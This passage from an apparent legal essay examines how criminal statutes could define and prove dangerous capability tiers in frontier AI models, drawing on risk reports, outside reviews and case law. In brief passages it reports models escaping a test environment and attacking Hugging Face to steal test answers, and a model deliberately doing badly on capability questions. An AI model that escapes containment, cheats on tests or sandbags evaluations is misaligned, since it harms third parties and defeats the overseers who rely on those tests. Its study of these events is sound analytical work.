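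Anthropic's decisions on biology and chemistry are harder to classify. In 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model therefore records a precaution, not a finding that the model would give such help. The company now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

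| Model and date | Threshold | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule out crossing |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical (cyber) | Could not rule out crossing |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical (cyber) | Crossed |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1 | "Treated" as crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | CB-2 | Not crossed |

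Anthropic usually says it "treats" a model as having CB-1 capabilities, as it did with Opus 5.5. It is unclear from this wording whether the company believes the model could help someone make a known weapon or is only being careful. The difference hardly matters for a safety policy, because the safeguards are the same either way, but it would matter a great deal in a criminal trial. The company's lawyers would surely argue that it had never admitted the model had those capabilities.

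Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 has become less certain as its models have improved. It placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If a statute had set the threshold at "significant help", the same evidence might have put the model in the higher tier.

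Anthropic again decided against placing Mythos 5.1 in CB-2, with some uncertainty. It relied largely on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model. They found that it lacked strategic judgement, original ideas of expert quality and a sound sense of how far to trust its own advice. Specialists can disagree about all three, and better prompting might improve them. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz agreed in another post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

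Developers sometimes save effort by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, the risk that the model itself acts against people's interests, as very low. It reasoned in part that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk it had already assessed as very low. This method is sensible when new models appear every few weeks, but an error in the first assessment carries over to the next. The standard may also have changed between the two assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had recently updated its safety policy, including the CB-2 threshold and the threshold for models that automate AI research.

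### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has tended to accept their conclusions while criticising the evidence. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, crude answer options and a framing that could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy no longer helped either, because the models had reached the top of the scale. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses this problem.

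METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. A model's classification can therefore be right even if the developer had poor grounds for it at release.

In its August risk report, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and that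 its methods might not have detected a higher risk.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on automated AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a crime had depended on that threshold, METR could not have confirmed, even with this access, that Anthropic was on the lawful side of it.

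Much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible readings, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping competitors. In a trial, the accused would need to see such material to answer the charge, even if the court kept it from the public.

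### Proof beyond a reasonable doubt

Prosecutors would have the strongest case when a model has already done what the statute forbids. If logs record a model breaking out of a protected browser, and independent testers can repeat this with the same saved version, jurors can be sure that it has the ability, however many times it failed before. Prosecutors would still have to show that the testers did not create the ability through extra training or let the model find the answer online.

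A very high score could be almost as convincing. A model that would solve exactly half of the tasks in the class would score 36 or more out of 40 about once in eleven million tests. The defence would then have a stronger case challenging the choice of tasks than the arithmetic.

The score of 26 would probably not be enough by itself to convict. Courts do not define reasonable doubt as a percentage, and a 95% interval is a scientific convention with no special standing in a criminal trial. The 4% figure is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold would score 26 or more, not the chance that the developer is innocent. If officials tested 25 such models, they could expect about one to score that high, and a prosecutor might charge only that model's developer. A second test with 40 fresh tasks would be a fairer check. If the model solved 26 of those as well, its total would be 52 out of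 80, and a model exactly at the 50% threshold would score that high only about 0.5% of the time.

A precautionary classification could not prove that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's position on 7 August was that Astra might have reached the Critical level, which leaves an obvious reasonable doubt. Its position on 1 September would be much better evidence for a prosecutor, particularly with the examples supporting it.

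Negative evaluation results rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. In an ordinary prosecution, the accused does not need to prove this. But developers would have a serious problem under a statute that required them to show that their model was in the lower tier.

Prosecutors would have the most trouble with a tier that depends on whether a model might escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and good results on the companies' tests may only mean that training has taught the models to pass them. Two expert witnesses could then agree on every score and still disagree about whether the scores measured the risk.

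## Thresholds written outside the statute

The invented statute would be much clearer with a published list of the dangerous tasks, the tools that testers may use and the number of attempts they may allow. A legislature could put these details in the statute, but new models would soon make them outdated, and statutes are slow to change. Legislators therefore tend to delegate them. The British draft leaves them to a minister, while California lets each large developer write its own thresholds. The British draft also lets inspectors test a model by methods that its developer may not see.

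### Thresholds set by ministers and agencies

An agency can revise a definition more quickly than a legislature, and its staff usually know more about the technology. But courts can strike down a regulation on grounds that would not defeat a statute, as *Legal Considerations* points out. Delegations also vary in scope. The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have let an agency change only the compute figures in an otherwise fixed definition, while President Biden's executive order required the Commerce Department to choose the whole set of technical conditions.

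ControlAI's British draft requires the Home Secretary to issue regulations that specify the four precursor skills and set precautions against improving them. The regulations may also set evaluation methods, thresholds and indicators that count as evidence of a material improvement. A developer could read the regulations before training a model, which is easier than guessing what an expert would call "meaningful". But under clause 13(3) the official thresholds are "not conclusive evidence", so a jury could decide that a model had materially improved even if it stayed below the official threshold on the official test.

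The regulations could also affect trials for much more serious offences. Under clause 8(3), unless there is evidence to the contrary, failing to take a prescribed precaution can be enough to show that a developer disregarded the risk of creating superintelligence. Disregarding that risk is part of an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so a technical rule about filtering training data could help determine whether a developer is convicted of it.

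Parliament would have limited control over what the Home Secretary wrote. Most of the regulations would stand unless Parliament voted to annul them, and the House of Commons last annulled a regulation in 1979. Parliament would have to vote in favour of adding a precursor skill. ControlAI seems to have intended the same for new "precursor accelerants", the research goals that can lead to a life sentence. However, clause 6(5), which requires the vote, refers to regulations made under clause 6(5) instead of clause 6(4), which contains the power to add them. Read literally, the draft lets a minister add a research goal without a vote.

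American courts allow officials to fill in the details of a crime if Congress has given them enough guidance. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), shepherds had grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's rules required. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead because Congress itself had made breaking the rules a crime and set the penalty.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is a closer analogy for regulating a fast-moving technology. Congress had let the Attorney General ban a new drug temporarily, without the usual lengthy procedure, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant known as Euphoria while such a ban was in force. They argued that Congress must give officials more specific guidance when the result is a new crime. The Court did not decide that question because it found this law specific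 enough either way. Officials had to consider the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice. The accused could also challenge the ban at trial.

Some justices want tighter limits on delegation. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), three of them would have struck down a law that let the Attorney General decide how sex-offender registration applied to people convicted before the law existed. The Court has kept the older, more lenient test, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

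Germany's Constitutional Court is stricter. In 2016 it struck down a provision of a beef-labelling law that made some breaches of European labelling rules punishable by up to a year in prison. A ministry decided which breaches were crimes by listing them in a regulation. The judges held that the legislature must itself decide what conduct to punish and may leave only the finer details to a ministry. In 2020 the court upheld a similarly constructed food-safety offence because the legislature had described the punishable conduct more fully.

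The European Court of Human Rights cares more about whether people can foresee what is criminal than about who wrote the details. Armenian prosecutors had charged a former president, Robert Kocharyan, with overthrowing the constitutional order, an offence that the criminal code defined by referring to articles of the constitution. Armenia's Constitutional Court asked the European court whether an offence could be defined this way. Advisory opinion P16-2019-001 (2020) said it could, provided that the two texts together let people foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what conduct is criminal. It added that the referenced text must not extend the offence beyond what the criminal provision sets out.

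Clause 13 of the British draft would probably satisfy that test, because it refers expressly to the regulations and a developer could read both. It would fare worse in Germany. The draft gives the Home Secretary some guidance, including a list of subjects that the precautions must cover. Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must also explain to Parliament which threats each precaution addresses and how it is supposed to work. But the offence consists of failing to do whatever the regulations require, and the Home Secretary also sets the maximum fine, whereas in *Grimaud* Congress had fixed the penalty.

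None of this would invalidate the clause in Britain, where Parliament may delegate as it pleases. Breaking ministerial safety regulations is already a crime under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Defendants can still argue that a minister exceeded the power Parliament gave, and they can do so in the criminal trial itself. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), the case of a man convicted of smoking on a train. (He was allowed to make the argument, and lost.)

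Regulations that are easy to update can also change too often for developers to follow. The draft requires the Home Secretary to review the reasons for the precautions at least every six months. A 130-day training run could easily begin under one set of precautions and end under another. The draft does not protect a run already under way, although the regulations could.

### Thresholds set by the developer

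California lets companies set their own thresholds, a job the British draft gives to the Home Secretary. Under SB 53, a developer that passes the compute line and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that breaks its own framework.

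This was a deliberate response to the veto of SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a "light-touch approach" with no particular standards for companies' plans. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and gives officials ways to check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

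ControlAI's draft gives such frameworks much less weight. A developer charged with intentionally developing superintelligence can't defend itself by showing that it followed a voluntary code.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a complaint about OpenAI showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests. It solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor solved eight. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High capability but was not certain that it did.

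The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model at this level, in case the model deceived its developer or sabotaged research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

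According to OpenAI's system card, the company intended to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework. The ambiguous version was therefore in force on the day of release, and OpenAI published its explanation along with the model.

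Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, saw no ambiguity in the framework. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also said that High cyber capability would trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but qualified this with "probably". The qualifier gives OpenAI some support, since it suggests that even a careful reader outside the dispute was unsure.

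Even on OpenAI's reading, it is debatable whether the safeguards were required. The company had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. According to its system card, a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

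If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's position looks weak. The company was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it admitted that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that "reach" the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A lawyer could still argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was never proven to have reached the threshold, because OpenAI treated it as High only as a precaution.

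No official ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The same condition caused trouble again in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI models worked independently for days. The Midas Project's founder argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI now needed the safeguards even on its own reading. He also thought they had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI was supposed to halt development. But he conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited covered "all severity levels", as the definition requires. Both arguments appear in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*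 (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), although SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million.

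The attorney general may have good reasons for choosing the older laws. When a business is accused under the unfair competition law of misleading the public, California courts ask whether its statements were likely to deceive people. An ambiguous promise can easily deceive people, so ambiguity would help OpenAI less in this suit than in a dispute over what its framework required.

### If breaking a company's own framework were a crime

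If California replaced the civil penalty with a prison sentence, a developer would have little basis to claim it lacked notice of a rule it had written and published itself. It would also know better than anyone what the rule was meant to require.

If the offence is breaking a developer's own safety framework, it would differ from one company to the next. Suppose one developer promises to test every model with extra training before release, while another promises only "appropriate" testing. Both then release equally dangerous models after the same brief test, without extra training. The first developer has committed a crime and the second probably has not, only because the first made a more specific promise. This would give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

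The law's usual remedies for ambiguity would not solve this problem. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. In criminal cases, they resolve doubts about a statute in favour of the accused. With a framework offence, the drafter and the accused are the same company, so under the criminal rule it would benefit from its own unclear drafting. A judge might avoid that result by treating the meaning of the framework as a question of fact for the jury. The prosecution would then have to prove its reading beyond a reasonable doubt, and a company could hope for an acquittal if an outside reader said only that this reading was "probably" right.

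Existing frameworks contain much loose wording. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Numbers would help a court, but they would not protect the public if a company could choose them freely, because it could set its threshold at 39 tasks out of 40 and still comply.

A developer could also rewrite the offence by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. There are good reasons to allow this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework and tightening its controls. But changes can also weaken a framework. The Future of Life Institute accused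 Anthropic of retreating from its commitments to pause development and asked it to reverse the change. Under a criminal statute, a company that expected to break a promise would have a strong incentive to withdraw it first.

It may also be unclear which document the statute enforces. Besides the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* that uses terms from legislation, such as "systemic risk" and "critical safety incidents". If the two set different thresholds for the same danger, a court would have to decide which one applies before it could say what the company had done wrong.

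The U.S. Supreme Court has also limited how far legislatures may hand their power to private parties. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), a city ordinance let two-thirds of the property owners on a street decide how far back everyone had to build. The Court overturned the conviction of a man who had built over the line. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, by agreement with miners' representatives, set working hours for their competitors. The justices called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

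These cases would not help OpenAI much in a dispute over its own framework, because the company made rules only for itself. They would matter if a criminal statute required every developer to follow a standard written by the largest companies, because small developers could then object that their rivals had defined the crime. A legislature could largely avoid the objection by giving an official the final decision on the standard. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a later coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them.

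### Tests the developer may not see

Under clause 25 of the British draft, an inspector can require a developer to give access to an AI system and can then test it. The inspector may forbid the developer to watch or record the test, except where strictly necessary to provide technical help. The developer may also be barred from keeping any record of the test's design, content or detailed results. The Home Secretary may publish only general conclusions, and must make sure nobody can work out the methods from them.

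The case for keeping the official tasks secret is strong. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. A developer who knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. Models can also cheat without being told to, as OpenAI's models did in July when they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Developers keep some of their own tests unpublished for similar reasons, as OpenAI did with a set of biology questions used on GPT-5.3-Codex.

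A model could spoil a test by deliberately doing badly on it, even if the test had been kept secret from the model and its developer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities.

Whether a secret test is fair depends on what it is used to prove. Drivers have no right to know where the police have put a speed camera, because the speed limit is public and the camera only measures whether they obeyed it. If a statute made it a crime to release a model that fails a secret official test, the test would set the legal limit itself, so developers could not see the rule they had to follow.

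The EU's Court of Justice has rejected a secret rule of this sort. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had listed the forbidden items in an annex to a regulation and kept the annex secret for security reasons. In *Heinrich* (2009), the court held that an unpublished annex could not impose obligations on passengers. Similarly, Britain's Statutory Instruments Act 1946 gives people charged with breaching a ministerial regulation a defence if the government had not published it by the time of the alleged offence, unless the government had taken reasonable steps to make the content known.

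Under the British draft, prosecutors could use a secret test only as evidence of something that the Act or the regulations define, such as a material improvement. Failing the test would not itself be an offence. But the wording is so open-ended that jurors might adopt the inspector's conclusion, and the secret test would then define the offence in practice.

How much a developer loses depends on which part of the test is secret.

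| What officials keep secret | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| The individual tasks, chosen at random from a class that the law describes | Write similar tasks and estimate the likely score |
| The tools, prompts and extra training | Try several methods, without knowing which one counts |
| The score that puts a model in the higher tier | Only guess how close the model is |

Keeping the tasks secret is the easiest to justify. Students know what subjects an examination covers without seeing the questions, and developers could prepare in the same way. They would still face some risk from chance. If the invented developer's model would solve 42.5% of all tasks in the class, it would solve at least half the tasks in about one in five official 40-task tests. Secret elicitation methods would be harder to defend, since the difference between 17 and 26 solved tasks in the invented case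 came entirely from better elicitation.

The draft lets inspectors "operate, test and interact with" a system, which might include training it further. A developer barred from watching could not tell whether the inspectors had found a dangerous ability or trained it into the model. To answer the charge, the defence would need the logs, the scoring rules and probably the tasks, but clause 25(7) contains no express exception for criminal trials.

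English courts follow *R v H* (2004), in which the House of Lords held that prosecutors may withhold sensitive evidence with a judge's permission, but only if the trial remains fair. Otherwise they must disclose it or drop the case. The government might therefore have to choose between convicting one developer and keeping a test secret so that it can still be used on the others.

One possible compromise is that experts bound to secrecy could examine an AI test. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey drivers challenged a breath-alcohol machine. Independent experts examined its software and found faults, and the state's highest court accepted the machine's readings subject to conditions. A similar examination of an AI test would help a court judge whether the result was reliable, but it would come too late to help the developer decide whether to release the model.

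Secret tests fit more easily with official orders, which give the developer warning. But clause 29 of the draft requires an emergency direction to state the evidence or assessment behind it, while clause 25(7) prevents the Home Secretary from revealing how the inspectors tested the model. The developer might learn only that its model had become too good at hacking. It would know that it had to stop, but would have little information to help it fix the model or show that the inspectors were wrong.

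## What the developer must have known, and when

A developer may misjudge its model's tier because its own measurements are poor, the statute is vaguely worded or the official test is secret. The mental element of the offence largely determines whether such a mistake can lead to a conviction. An honest mistake is enough for an acquittal if prosecutors must prove that the developer knew its model was in tier 2, but it is no defence under strict liability as to tier.

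### How far a mental element can rescue an unclear offence

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a record shop that also sold smoking accessories, argued that the rule was too vague. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule. The justices said that requiring knowledge or intent can make a law less vague, especially when the complaint is that the law gives too little notice of what it forbids. The words "marketed for use" in effect required intent, because a shop can hardly market goods for drug use without intending that use.

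*Screws v. United States* (1945) shows the limit of using a willfulness requirement to cure a vague law. Claude Screws, a Georgia sheriff, and two other officers beat to death Robert Hall, a Black man they had arrested. Federal prosecutors charged them with "willfully" depriving Hall of his constitutional rights. The officers argued that nobody could list those rights in advance. Four justices saved the statute by reading "willfully" as an intent to violate a right that the Constitution's text, a statute or earlier decisions had already made definite. Three dissenters thought the crime remained undefined even with the word "willfully".

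Adding "knowingly" to the invented statute would help a developer who honestly underestimates how heavily its chips were used, because the training compute is a definite number that the developer got wrong. It would help much less when the tier depends on elicitation. The developer knows that its model solved 17 tasks with one set of tools and might solve more with another. If the statute doesn't settle which tools count, jurors must decide what tier 2 means before they can decide whether the developer knew that its model was in it. Adding the word also wouldn't stop a prosecutor from choosing the testers.

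### Strict liability and negligence

American courts accept strict liability mainly for regulatory offences with light penalties. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle at Harold Staples's home that had been altered to fire automatically. That made it a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered one carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said it had never fired automatically for him. The statute did not mention a mental element, but the Supreme Court required proof that he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. The justices relied partly on the harsh penalty and on the large number of Americans who own guns lawfully.

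A model with an undiscovered hacking ability is much like the rifle in *Staples*. Prosecutors would prefer to compare it to the hand grenades in *United States v. Freed* (1971), where the Court did not require proof that the owner knew they were unregistered. Anyone holding a grenade knows it is dangerous, and the same may be true of anyone training one of the world's largest models. But the owner in *Freed* at least knew that he had grenades. Canada's Supreme Court goes further than *Staples*, having held in *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985) that a legislature may not imprison people for offences that require no fault.

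Under a negligence standard, jurors would ask whether a reasonable developer would have realised that the model was in tier 2. In the invented case, a reasonable developer would probably have tested further, because the compute estimate was only 10% below the threshold and the test had only 40 tasks. But if further testing with the methods of the day would also have given a low score, the accused developer can argue that more care would not have revealed the model's tier.

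Following common practice may not be enough to show that a developer took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American civil case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned the crews about. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care. Jurors could conclude the same about the few companies that build the largest models.

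### Recklessness and knowledge

Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. Suppose that, before testing, the developer thought every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After a score of 17 out of 40, there is about a 17% chance that the model would solve at least half of the whole class. That is far too low to count as knowledge, but a jury could easily call it a substantial risk. A real developer would also have evidence from earlier models, which could raise or lower that figure.

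Under a recklessness standard, prosecutors could use a company's own cautious statements as evidence against it. OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra would be excellent evidence that the company knew of the risk. OpenAI would argue that it did not take the risk unreasonably, because it tightened security and paused some work. A company that made the same statement but changed nothing could not make that argument.

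A knowledge standard protects developers most, but a developer can know the facts without knowing their legal significance. In *United States v. International Minerals* (1971), a company was charged with "knowingly" violating a safety regulation after it shipped sulphuric acid without the required description on the shipping papers. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the company knew of the regulation, since anyone who handles dangerous acids should expect rules about them. However, a shipper who honestly believed that the acid was distilled water would not be guilty.

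Applied to compute, this reasoning protects a developer who miscounts its chip-hours, but not one who knows that its chips performed 1.2×10^26 operations and wrongly believes that the statute excludes repeated calculations. Developers would therefore still bear the risk of gaps in the counting rules even if the statute required knowledge.

*Ruan v. United States* (2022) is more favourable to developers. Juries had convicted two doctors of unlawfully prescribing opioids. A federal regulation allows registered doctors to prescribe such drugs for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of practice. The Supreme Court held that, once a defendant shows that he was authorised to prescribe, the prosecution must prove that he knew or intended that his prescriptions were unauthorised. It stressed that the regulation was imprecise and that prescribing is normally useful. It also rejected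 the government's proposed test of whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to comply, because that would judge him by what a hypothetical reasonable doctor believed.

Releasing AI models is also normally lawful and useful, so a court might follow *Ruan* and require proof that the developer knew its model belonged in tier 2. Jurors could still reject an implausible denial, because the Court in *Ruan* accepted that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the more readily a jury may conclude that the accused did not hold it.

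A developer also cannot always protect itself by avoiding knowledge of what its model can do. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) was a civil patent case, but the Supreme Court took its test of wilful blindness from criminal law. Under that test, a person counts as knowing a fact if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. An AI company might meet the test if it halted an evaluation because the score was rising, or gave outside evaluators a weakened version of its model, but probably not if it skipped an evaluation to save money.

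The table assumes that the model really was in tier 2 and that the developer took no precautions.

| What the developer did before release | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested thoroughly and got a clearly low score | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Scored 17 out of 40 and tested no further | Guilty | Probably guilty | Arguable | Not guilty |
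| Ran no tests on a large new model | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty if aware of the risk | Not guilty unless wilfully blind |
| Scored 39 out of 40 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

A large company's knowledge may also be scattered. One engineer may know the compute total and another the test results, while the manager who approves the release knows neither. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew. In English law, by contrast, prosecutors have traditionally had to prove a guilty mind in one of the company's most senior people, although Parliament has widened that rule for economic crimes.

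### The British draft

Clause 7 of the May draft punishes "reckless disregard" as well as intention, and clause 8 defines the term. A person shows reckless disregard if their activities carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, or helping to develop it, and they either "failed to give due consideration" to that risk or went ahead despite it. It must also be the case that a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently.

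A developer could therefore be reckless without having thought about the risk. The House of Lords rejected that idea for criminal damage in *R v G* (2003), holding that a person is reckless only if aware of the risk. In that case, two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. ControlAI chose a test closer to negligence for an offence that can carry a life sentence. But the test compares the accused with someone who has the same resources, so small firms would not be judged by the standards of the largest laboratories.

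Under clause 8(2), a material improvement in a precursor skill is enough to presume a substantial risk. New general-purpose models are often better at hacking than their predecessors, so the presumption could apply to much of the industry's ordinary work. It could also apply with hindsight, because the clause does not specify when the evidence of improvement must have existed. In the invented case, a court might presume from the later score of 26 that the risk had existed all along.

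The presumption does not settle whether the developer was reckless. The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was from the information "available to the person", and any failure to act on warnings or test results. A developer that tested its model well and had good reason to believe the low score could still be acquitted. The court must also take account of extra precautions, but not those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system after its creation, so a developer might get little credit for training a model in a sealed facility.

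The draft is less clear about what a developer must know when deploying a model. Clause 9 makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in" deploying or operating a superintelligent system. Every developer who releases a model does so intentionally, but it is unclear whether the developer must also know that the model is superintelligent. English courts would probably require some awareness. In *B v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a boy of 15 was charged with inciting a girl under 14 to an indecent act, under a statute that did not address mistakes about age. The House of Lords held that prosecutors had to prove that he did not genuinely believe she was 14 or over.

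### Italy's gross negligence rule

The Italian government's June 2026 draft of Article 437-bis punished both intentional and grossly negligent omission of safeguards. Intentional omission carried the full sentence, while gross negligence reduced it by a sixth to a third. If the omission endangered someone's life, gross negligence therefore carried a sentence of about eight months to four years and two months. Tampering with a system was an offence only if it was intentional.

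According to its explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica document, the government chose gross negligence to punish only glaring failures of care. It did not want to criminalise every departure from a technical standard in a field where standards change quickly and national, European and international ones coexist.

Before the official gazette published the final text, Rinaldini (2026) reported in *Intelligenza artificiale* one change to these rules, a separate provision for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. The prison sentence ranges that NT+ Diritto gives for the published decree match those in the draft. Gross negligence probably remains the minimum for developers, since neither account suggests that the government dropped it. This matters because Italian law punishes serious crimes only when they are intentional, unless the statute expressly covers negligence.

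The model for the rule was Article 590-sexies of the Penal Code, on medical negligence, which protects doctors who follow suitable clinical guidelines. In 2018 Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, interpreted it to mean that these doctors are liable for unskilful treatment only if the lack of skill is gross. AI developers do not yet have equally mature guidelines. According to Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia*, Article 437-bis is also Italy's first general criminal provision on the safety of high-risk systems, so there are no judgments under it to show what counts as gross. Rinaldini fears that courts may read the negligence rule so broadly that it becomes strict liability in practice, contrary to the constitutional principle that criminal responsibility is personal.

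A developer who wrongly believes that its system is not high-risk may have a defence under Article 47 of the Italian Penal Code. Under that article, a mistake about a law other than the criminal law can excuse the accused if it leads to a mistake about the facts of the offence. Italian courts apply this rule narrowly. When a criminal provision borrows a definition from another law, they often treat the definition as part of the criminal law, so only an unavoidable mistake about it excuses the accused.

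Rinaldini points out that a company can be liable under Decree 231 even if nobody identifies the individual offender, which could well happen when many teams work on one system. According to Studio Cataldi, hiring outside suppliers does not automatically protect the company either.

### Firms that do not test

A knowledge requirement seems to reward ignorance. A careful developer that finds a dangerous ability must take expensive precautions or risk prison, while a careless rival with an equally dangerous model has no records proving that it knew. Wilful blindness applies only if the rival already believed that its model probably had the ability.

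The incentive to avoid testing has limits. Companies need to know what their models can do to sell them, and customers who buy a model for security work will want to see its scores. A company is more likely to skip the expensive part of testing, such as extra training to bring out hidden abilities, than to do no testing. It can then truthfully say that it found nothing alarming in its tests.

Clause 8 of the British draft covers failing to consider a risk, so it protects a company without test results less than a pure knowledge requirement would. But the court's duty to consider ignored test results applies only when the company has some. The duty to consider "available" information might cover results that a company could easily have obtained, although "available" more naturally means information that already exists.

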